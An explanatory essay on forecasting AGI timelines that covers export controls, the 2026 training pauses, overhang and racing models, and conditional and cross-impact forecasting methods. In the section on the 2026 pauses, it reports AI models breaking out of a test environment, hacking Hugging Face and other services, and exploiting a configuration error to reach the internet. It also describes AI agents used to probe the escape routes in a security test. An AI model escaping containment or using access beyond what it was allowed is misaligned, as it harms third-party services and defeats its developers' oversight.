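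A steady gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. Followers can read the leaders' papers, use the leaders' models to produce training data, and skip approaches that didn't work, so without the controls, Chinese companies might have closed the gap completely. The evidence partly supports both of the usual views: the controls probably reduced Chinese compute, and they also redirected some effort towards efficiency and domestic chips. Nobody has shown how many months of capability Chinese companies lost as a result.

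Limits on chip exports affect the worldwide date of AGI more indirectly, because American companies are ahead. A larger lead would give them more room to slow down without being overtaken. This is presumably why Amodei's plan for slowing AI development includes strict export limits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes the plan.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on.

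The pauses that followed mostly affected reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic's later delay affected pre-training, which comes first and takes the most time and money.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, work on products |
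| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests with AI agents |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research, sales of current models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the summer pauses, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists what continued unchanged. OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra until it could move that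 work to more secure systems, and that it told the White House it planned to delay the release.

The delay was fairly short. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had restarted the large run, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and planned to release it soon, with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, its engineers had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research systems. The agents reached the internet and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The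 public learned of the resumption only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

#### From a call to a delay

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic acted on this endorsement in November by delaying pre-training. In February it had withdrawn a formal commitment to pause under certain conditions, so the delay was voluntary.

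Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and more confidence in its alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for part of the delay, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if security was still not good enough in January.

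### Whether the pauses affected the pace

The effect of a pause is best measured against the company's own schedule without it, which neither company has published. Rivals are a poor comparison because they had also endorsed slowing down, and any of them might have sped up to take advantage. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but gives no figure.

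Part of Anthropic's delay may have happened anyway. Investors were becoming more cautious about AI spending that autumn, and an editor at the news site Semafor argued that slowing down suits the companies because each new model costs more than the last. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is only weak evidence that investors didn't mind, because a broker recommended the shares and an index provider added them to an index the same day.

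KSL pointed out that METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic covers the weeks around Amodei's September essay. But METR's work ended in October, before the pre-training delay, and the models it examined resulted from earlier decisions, so the finding can't show whether the call had any effect.

Even with perfect access to the test scores, we might not be able to tell whether a stop had slowed progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a complete two-week stop would set the score back by half a point, and a six-week stop by 1.6 points. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above its company's trend on a similar index, so ordinary variation between models is larger than the effect of either stop. The next Claude model will probably arrive months after its training starts, and a longer delay might not be noticeable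 until the second half of 2027.

#### Costs that last longer than a pause

The safeguards that OpenAI introduced during its pauses could slow research more than the pauses did. The company estimates that its new monitoring requires compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. How much time this adds depends on how the pace of research responds to compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the pace rises with the square root of research compute, so halving compute cuts the pace to 71% of its previous level.

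Suppose monitoring added 20% to the cost of all of OpenAI's research compute. The compute left for research would fall by a sixth, and research would slow by about 9%. Over a year, that would be a delay of about a month, compared with 25 days for the two-week and 11-day pauses combined. The actual increase is probably smaller because much research compute doesn't need this monitoring. If it were 10%, research would lose about 17 days a year.

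Whether safety work delays AI capabilities also depends on where its compute comes from. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months from an Automated Coder to AI better than top human experts, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In this scenario, moving ten percentage points from customers to safety doesn't change when any capability arrives. Taking them from capability research instead would add a little over a month, by Gan's equations. The delay is short partly because compute doubles every six months, so capability research soon has more chips than before the cut, even with a smaller share.

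#### A brake on the software loop

In November Amodei also proposed that companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* describes a shorter wait, in which companies could not use any new model for capability research in the first 14 days after its training. Amodei compared this shorter wait to the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

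Suppose a company finishes a better model every six months, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. If researchers must wait three months to use each new model, they spend half their time with the older one, and the average pace is about 8% lower than it would be without the wait. If each new model doubled the pace instead, the same wait would lower the average by 25%. So the rule slows research only slightly when AI contributes little to it, and more as the feedback gets stronger. It would not stop the feedback loop, because researchers would still get each new model eventually.

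### The overhang argument

A pause in AI training may delay progress by less time than the pause lasts. Critics of pauses argue that chips keep accumulating while training is on hold, creating an overhang. When the pause ends, companies can immediately train much larger models, and several years of progress may happen in a short time.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and a milestone needs a training run 100 times as large as today's. If governments don't halt training and algorithms don't change, reaching the milestone takes five years. Now suppose governments halt all large training runs for two years, after which the chip stock again grows 2.5-fold a year.

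| What happens to the chip stock during the halt | Stock after two years | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.25 times | None |
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | 1.7 times | 1.4 years |
| Companies buy no chips | 0.5 times | 2.8 years |

In the first case, the halt does not delay the milestone, and the first training run after the halt can be 6.25 times as large as the last one before it, so researchers would have less opportunity to notice problems in intermediate models.

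Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so if they can't train better models, investors may see less reason to pay for new data centres. Purchases would only need to fall by two-thirds to produce the middle row, if 30% of chips drop out of use each year, as in GATE. Growing the stock 2.5-fold in a year then means buying 1.8 times the existing stock, while growing it 1.3-fold means buying 0.6 times. If purchases stopped completely, the stock would shrink, and the halt would delay the milestone by longer than it lasted.

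The closest row depends largely on how long investors expect the halt to last. Companies have signed long leases, and data centres take years to build, so purchases would probably continue for some time after training stopped. Companies could also use the chips to serve customers, who would still be paying for existing models. A short halt is therefore likely to leave an overhang that is large for the halt's length but small in absolute terms. If the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises only 11% in six weeks. The reply is stronger for a halt that investors expect to last for years.

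If researchers can still run small experiments, they may develop better methods while chips accumulate, which makes the later jump larger. But some methods can be shown to work only in large training runs, and engineers would have no practice at running much bigger ones.

AI has benefited from an overhang before. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily redesign them for AI. The world's supply of AI compute has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which shows how quickly an industry can expand when the capacity already exists. But nobody had paused AI development, and the growth took more than four years and a great deal of new investment, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do with chips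 left idle by a pause.

### A model of racing and caution

Competitive pressure gives companies a reason not to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says this pressure acts on both companies and countries. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no single actor is willing to stop on its own, as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

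*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

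A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

#### What teams know about each other

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to be less cautious than the leader by more than Δ, so its AI would be safe with a probability just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford caution only up to

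s = Δ/e,

or 1 if that is smaller. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%. A narrow lead leaves little room for caution.

Now suppose that nobody knows even their own skill. If a team reduces its caution slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the reduction makes a disaster more likely only if the team wins, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so it takes more risk. Balancing the two effects gives

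s = μ/(n × e),

again up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own skill, the same reasoning gives s = c/(1 + e × (n − 1)), so better teams are more careful.

The table gives the average risk of disaster when enmity is full (e = 1) and skill matters twice as much as caution (μ = 2).

| Teams | Nobody knows any skill level | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
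| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more information both raise the risk here. Information raises it because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to gamble. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman drew this conclusion generally, but it has exceptions. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when two teams know everything and 56% when each knows only its own skill. With μ = 2, e = 0.2 and each team knowing only its own skill, adding a third team lowers the risk from 12% to 9%, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and therefore more careful.

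#### How well the model fits

The model contains no dates, but it assumes that teams give up speed when they take more care, so anything that makes them less careful should also make AI arrive sooner. It predicts little caution in 2026 because the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's delay goes against that prediction. Anthropic may have expected to stay competitive anyway, or may not regard a rival's success as such a bad outcome.

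The main objection is that the model has only one race, in which each team chooses once, the first to finish gets everything, and nobody can respond, make an agreement or pass a law. In reality, a company whose AI model comes out two months after a rival's can still earn billions from it, and can change its mind about safety before the next release. A company therefore loses much less from a short delay than it would in the model. The model would be more realistic if one company expected automating AI research to give it an unbeatable advantage.

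Caution also doesn't always slow development. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks of training to pauses because its research systems were not secure enough. Securing them beforehand might have taken less time.

The result about information complicates Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside each company, because rivals could learn from their reports how close the race is. But evaluators can also check that companies comply with an agreement to slow down, which the model leaves out. UA.News reports that such an agreement might count as illegal collusion between competitors, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. This is one reason to prefer a law, which would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. However, Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

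### How forecasts change what they predict

Forecasts of AI can influence these decisions and so change when the predicted events happen. The best-documented example is Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who in 1996 called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because chip makers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. The American chip industry's association had used the trend as the baseline for its technology plans, so suppliers and manufacturers could prepare for the same dates.

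There is less evidence about how AGI forecasts affect investment. Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts to raise or lower it, but give no evidence of the size of the effect. Investors also look at revenue and at the AI models themselves, which influence forecasts too, so an increase in investment after an optimistic forecast may have the same cause as the forecast. To isolate the forecast's effect, a researcher would need a forecast that changed for an unrelated reason, such as the discovery of a mistake in its calculations.

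Forecasts can also prompt rivals to join the race to build AGI. A government that expects AGI soon may decide it must not come second, and then spend more or reject regulation. This is largely conjecture, because officials have many reasons besides published forecasts to fear losing a race.

Some forecasters openly want to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues used their November 2026 forecast, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The employees' statement in July gave the possibility that companies were close to automating AI research as a reason for governments to prepare ways of slowing it. Both documents show that people use forecasts to call for decisions, but not that a forecast caused one. Anthropic, for example, has its own data on how fast its research is speeding up, so it may have delayed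 pre-training regardless of what outsiders predicted.

If a forecast persuades people to slow AI development, it may turn out wrong because they believed it. Lifland and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but if one happens, their predicted date will be harder to check.

A forecaster who knows how strongly people will react to a forecast can account for it. Suppose investors expect AGI in 15 years, but at their current spending it would arrive in 10. For each year a forecast shortens their expectation, they increase spending enough to bring AGI forward by 0.2 years. If the forecaster publishes 10 years and everyone believes it, AGI arrives in 9. A forecast of 8.75 years would come true, because 10 − 0.2 × (15 − 8.75) = 8.75. If each year of shortened expectations instead led to regulation that delayed AGI by 0.2 years, a forecast of about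 10.8 years would come true. The technical evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference of about two years comes entirely from how people react.

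## Expert judgement, conditional forecasts and scenarios

People who give a date for AGI in a survey have usually made some guess about how investors and governments will behave, how fast companies can install chips, and whether there will be enough electricity. The date alone doesn't reveal these guesses, and two people can give the same date for incompatible reasons.

### What a single date hides

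The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its spring 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The survey's headline date of 2050 assumes that this agreement will happen. On that assumption, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

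If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The panel's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a running cost of no more than five times that of human labour. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore delay AGI by this definition even if a company had already built a capable enough system.

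Suppose one respondent forecasts AGI in 2050 because they think research is getting steadily harder. Another expects AGI in 2040 if there is enough electricity and in 2060 if there isn't, thinks the two are equally likely, and answers 2050 as a compromise. If governments then approve hundreds of new power plants, the second respondent should move to an earlier date, but the first has little reason to change their forecast.

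The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a LEAP survey from late 2025, in which experts and superforecasters often gave similar numbers but explained them very differently. Some thought the rapid construction of data centres was a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would bring in enough revenue to justify it. A fall in AI share prices would probably mean much more to the first group.

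In the same survey, the median expert expected the world to have 92 GW of very large data centres by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. SemiAnalysis has since forecast about 50 GW of new data-centre capacity in 2027 alone. The two figures don't count exactly the same sites, but if SemiAnalysis is roughly right, capacity will pass 92 GW well before 2030. Experts who had the 92 GW figure in mind when they estimated when AGI would arrive may have given dates that are too late. We can't correct for this, because nobody asked them for an AGI date at a given level of data-centre capacity.

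Other signs suggest that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. A comment below the institute's article points out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, up from the 3 that earlier models had together solved. In the spring survey, the median expert thought AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These tests are narrow, though, and don't show how long the rest of the work in the panel's definition of AGI will take.

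A median also leaves out much of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the total variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years, someone who doesn't know which expert to trust should use a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years.

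Surveys, prediction platforms and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find significant. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These methods are less independent than they appear, because people who answer surveys can read the platforms and the models, and forecasters using any of the three methods see the same new AI systems. Question wording can also shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

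### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event, assuming that another event does or does not happen. This makes at least one of the forecaster's assumptions visible and allows a simple check.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of a serious power shortage and a 40% chance of an automated AI researcher by 2030, falling to 20% if there is a shortage. Those three answers determine a fourth, the probability p of an automated researcher without a shortage. The overall probability has to be the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely a shortage is:

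0.4 = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × p,

so p must be 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.5 instead has contradicted themselves and must change at least one answer, for example by lowering the overall probability to 35%.

Some answers are impossible whatever p is. If the forecaster put the chance of an automated researcher at 90% given a shortage, the shortage case alone would contribute 45 percentage points to the overall probability, which is only 40%. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) gives the general limits. If A and B are the overall probabilities of two events, the probability of the first given the second must lie between (A + B − 1)/B and A/B. In Gordon's example, A is 0.5 and B is 0.6, so the conditional probability must lie between 0.17 and 0.83.

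Passing the check only means the answers are consistent. Someone who thinks a shortage makes no difference, and says 40% in both cases, passes too. We can also score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so if there is no shortage, we never learn whether 20% was a good estimate.

#### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

A conditional probability describes the cases in which an event happens, and those cases may differ from the others in more than the event itself. Power shortages, for example, are more likely during an investment boom, which also speeds up AI research. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a boom, and a shortage has an 80% chance with a boom and 20% without one. The table gives the probability of an automated researcher by 2030.

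| | Power shortage | No power shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Investment boom | 50% | 60% |
| No boom | 10% | 20% |
| Overall | 42% | 28% |

A shortage lowers the probability of an automated researcher by ten percentage points in both rows. But the overall probability is higher with a shortage than without one, because four out of five shortages happen during booms. A government that read the bottom row as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that cutting off electricity speeds up AI.

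A forecaster can avoid this by asking about the effect directly, or by choosing a condition that is close to random. A court ruling on a power plant's permit might be suitable if it depends on a technicality that has nothing to do with AI.

#### Which conditions to ask about

There are far more possible conditions than anyone has time to forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the most informative ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how much each outcome would change their view.

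An informative question needs an outcome that is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. In the power-shortage example, learning the answer moves the forecast from 40% to either 20% or 60%, a change of 20 percentage points. If an event would raise the forecast to 90% but had only a 1% chance of happening, the forecast would nearly always fall by half a point instead, and the average change would be about one point.

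Among questions with answers due by 2030, those that McCaslin and colleagues developed from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The study was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so its rankings don't carry over to AI timelines, and it had only eight forecasters. The researchers also say the process took a lot of work. But the method could show which events forecasters think would most change the date of AGI.

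### A pilot study of faster AI research

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) applied conditional forecasting to the software feedback loop. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. METR warns that the experts don't represent the field, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science.

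The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period ending before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

This standard is hard to meet if the supply of chips doesn't speed up as well. In the earlier worked example, compute and algorithms each contribute two doublings a year, four in total. Tripling that pace would take 12 doublings a year. If compute still contributes two, algorithms have to contribute ten, five times their usual rate. If algorithms improved only three times as fast, the overall pace would double.

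The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to speed up much. They expected any rapid acceleration to come mainly from better post-training, the work done on a model after its main training phase.

Participants then made the same forecast assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability. If AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecasts were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can do such projects would settle most of the disagreement. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, but nearly all of the movement comes from the superforecasters, and it is odd that the experts' median hardly changed. The experts may already have expected AI to manage such projects, or some may have raised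 their estimates while others lowered them.

If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's answers, the condition can have a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%, because a higher probability would by itself push the overall forecast above 8%. By this rough check, the superforecasters can't have thought such AI was likely.

Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many participants expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. A much stronger condition was that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. If that happened, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

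The groups disagreed most about what a faster pace would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such upheaval.

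METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and the forecasts rest on subjective judgement. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't resolve the main question either, because the estimate covers a single company and uses a different measure and a more recent baseline.

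### Newer conditional studies

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional forecasts to find out what people disagree about. They asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy, first without conditions and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

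The economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet their unconditional growth forecasts stayed fairly close to historical trends and to one another. Under the rapid scenario, their central forecast for growth rose to 3.5% a year, and the range of outcomes they considered plausible widened considerably. These conditional forecasts made it possible to see that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about how very capable AI would affect it, rather than how soon such AI would exist.

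A survey of AI timelines could use the same design by asking for AGI dates under slow, moderate and fast growth in compute. This would separate disagreement about how much compute there will be from disagreement about how much it matters.

The scenarios are broad. Even in the slow one, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. Respondents had to choose the scenario that fitted best, so someone who expects AI to stop improving altogether would still have to choose "slow". Karger and colleagues separately asked how much each of six policies would change economic growth, so a policy's effect does not have to be inferred from a conditional forecast.

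The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a LEAP survey with similar scenarios. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute says such comparisons partially identify the additional risk from rapid progress. A world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition or weaker regulation, either of which would raise the risk on its own.

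The same survey's forecast was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. To apply the forecast to timelines, we would also need to know how much a restriction slows research, since a company that can't release a model may still be able to use it internally.

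### Cross-impact analysis

Conditional questions usually deal with one event at a time. Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to handle many events that affect one another. They first used it in *Future*, a board game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether it happened. The back of the card listed how the event changed the probabilities of other events. Players could invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes did best by investing in a different event that led to the one they wanted.

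Gordon and a colleague programmed the method in 1968. In the version that Gordon describes, it works as follows:

1. Analysts choose a list of events. They have to choose carefully, because anything they leave out can have no influence.
2. Experts estimate the probability that each event happens by a given year.
3. For each pair, the experts estimate how the probability of one event changes if the other happens. Analysts check that the answers are coherent.
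4. A computer takes the events in random order, uses a random number to decide whether each one happens, and adjusts the odds of the others after each decision.
5. The computer repeats this many times. Analysts count how often each event happens, and can count combinations in the same way.

The adjustment uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the power-shortage example, a shortage lowers the probability of an automated researcher from 40% to 20%. The odds fall from 0.67 to 0.25, so a shortage multiplies them by 0.375. Suppose that a breakthrough in algorithms would triple the odds, which raises the probability from 40% to 67%. If both events happen, the computer multiplies both factors and gets odds of

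0.67 × 0.375 × 3 = 0.75,

or a probability of 43%.

That result assumes the breakthrough helps just as much during a shortage. If researchers needed a large training run to confirm it and had no power for one, the true probability might stay near 20%. This is a three-way effect, which a table of pairs cannot represent.

The number of judgements grows quickly even without three-way effects. Experts must make n² − n judgements for n events, because each event can affect every other. Ten events require 90 judgements, and 40 events, the upper end of what Gordon considers usual, require 1,560. Including the joint effect of each pair of events on each of the others would add 360 judgements for ten events.

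The random order is also a weakness for studying path dependence. In half the runs, the computer draws the outcome for the automated researcher before the outcome for the shortage, so the shortage comes too late to affect it. In reality, a shortage in 2027 can delay an automated researcher in 2029, but not the reverse. Later versions of the method added time steps partly for this reason.

Experts also need to know whether their initial estimates should already allow for the other events. If an expert has lowered a probability because a shortage seems likely, and the simulation lowers it again when a shortage happens, the method may count the shortage's effect twice.

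*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests that AI companies could use the method to study competition over the next few years. It cites Kilian and colleagues, who used the method in 2023 to generate scenarios for AI worldwide and found that different groups of scenarios carried different risks. But the paper adds that the method establishes correlations, not causes. This matters because Gordon also uses the table to test policies, by changing an event's probability and running the simulation again. If the experts based their answers on correlations, such a test can repeat the mistake in the investment-boom example.

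*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses a related method, cross-impact balance analysis, with language models playing the experts. The panel scores how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another, rather than estimating probabilities. A computer then updates the factors repeatedly until they settle into a consistent combination or a small cycle. Random shocks test whether the combination remains stable when the world departs from the panel's scores. The study isn't about AI timelines, but simulated experts would make it practical to collect the hundreds of judgements needed. It is less clear whether those judgements would be any good, because language models learn largely from what people have written, and people don't know how strong these interactions are.

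### Methods for when nobody trusts the probabilities

#### System dynamics

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, simulates stocks, the flows that fill and drain them, and the delays involved. If companies order more chips whenever compute is scarce, but the chips take two years to arrive, they will keep ordering while they wait and end up with too many. They will then cut their orders just as the next shortage is building up. A survey that asks for a date or a table of pairs would miss this cycle. GATE and the AI Futures Model also simulate feedback over time.

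The method's most famous and most disputed result comes from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues. Its model linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In the standard run, resources grew scarce, and industry and population collapsed during the twenty-first century. Doubling the resources led instead to a collapse caused by pollution.

Critics at the University of Sussex found that steady technical progress in resource use, farming and pollution control could avert the collapse. William Nordhaus objected that an earlier model by Forrester had little basis in data and left out prices, which would push people to replace scarce resources. Defenders of the later model reply that data up to 2000 followed its standard run fairly well. But several of its scenarios look much alike until then, so the match is weak evidence for a later collapse.

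Much of this dispute was about substitution, and so is the argument over whether AI labour can make up for scarce compute. In both cases, researchers can use a simulation to work out what follows from an assumption about substitution, but they need other evidence to tell whether the assumption is right.

#### Scenario planning

Scenario planners describe several different futures and ask what an organisation should do in each. Shell made the method famous by having its managers think through a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973.

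Researchers often start by ranking the relevant factors by impact and uncertainty, then build scenarios around those that rank high on both. Costa and Aparicio (2025) did this in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, using trends they found in academic databases, but they studied AI's effects on society rather than its arrival date. For timelines, two obvious factors would be the growth of compute and how much algorithms depend on it.

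Scenarios can include things that are hard to put into equations, such as a change of government. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios or comparing their importance, which makes it hard to decide what to prepare for first. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a scenario more vivid even as it makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only an 11% chance.

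Forecasts are more useful when their writers state the conditions. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives dates for later milestones, assuming that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase. A reader who expects a later arrival or more compute at least knows which assumption to change.

#### Exploratory modelling

In exploratory modelling, a term Steve Bankes of RAND introduced in 1993, analysts run a model under many combinations of assumptions and look for those that lead to a particular outcome. Unlike a Monte Carlo analysis, this doesn't require them to estimate how likely each combination is.

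The worked example is small enough to do by hand. The table gives the years until the capability arrives.

| | Needs 24 doublings | Needs 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 6 | 7.5 |
| Compute slows, algorithms unaffected | 8 | 10 |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | 12 | 15 |

Suppose a government wants to know when the wait could be longer than ten years. That happens only if growth in compute slows and algorithmic progress depends on compute, however many doublings are needed. The government could then concentrate on finding out how strong that dependence is, even if it can't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

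With real models, analysts run thousands of combinations and have a computer search for the pattern. Lifland and colleagues did something similar when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate for Anthropic, although their model began with probabilities. The main danger is a mistake that every run shares, such as a missing feedback loop, which no combination of parameters can correct.

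### Tying forecasts to choices

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts much as military planners treat scenarios. Planners prepare for some crises because they are plausible and would do great damage, without first agreeing on how likely they are.

The review is partly an experiment in which language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The drafts contained wrong or invented citations and sometimes overstated how confident a source was. The researchers say they checked every reference and corrected such errors. Because the review summarises other people's work, its agreement with existing forecasts is not further evidence for them.

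Sarma and colleagues' most useful advice here is to tie forecasts to choices by asking conditional questions, such as how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. An official who learns only that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything they do would change that chance.

But officials don't make choices at random, so this advice runs into the problem with conditional probabilities. Suppose forecasters expect AGI sooner if Congress passes a law to slow AI down. They may think Congress would act only if AI were already advancing alarmingly fast, and still believe the law would delay AGI. To learn the law's effect, Congress would have to ask how the date would differ with and without the law if everything up to the vote were the same. The forecast might also influence the vote.

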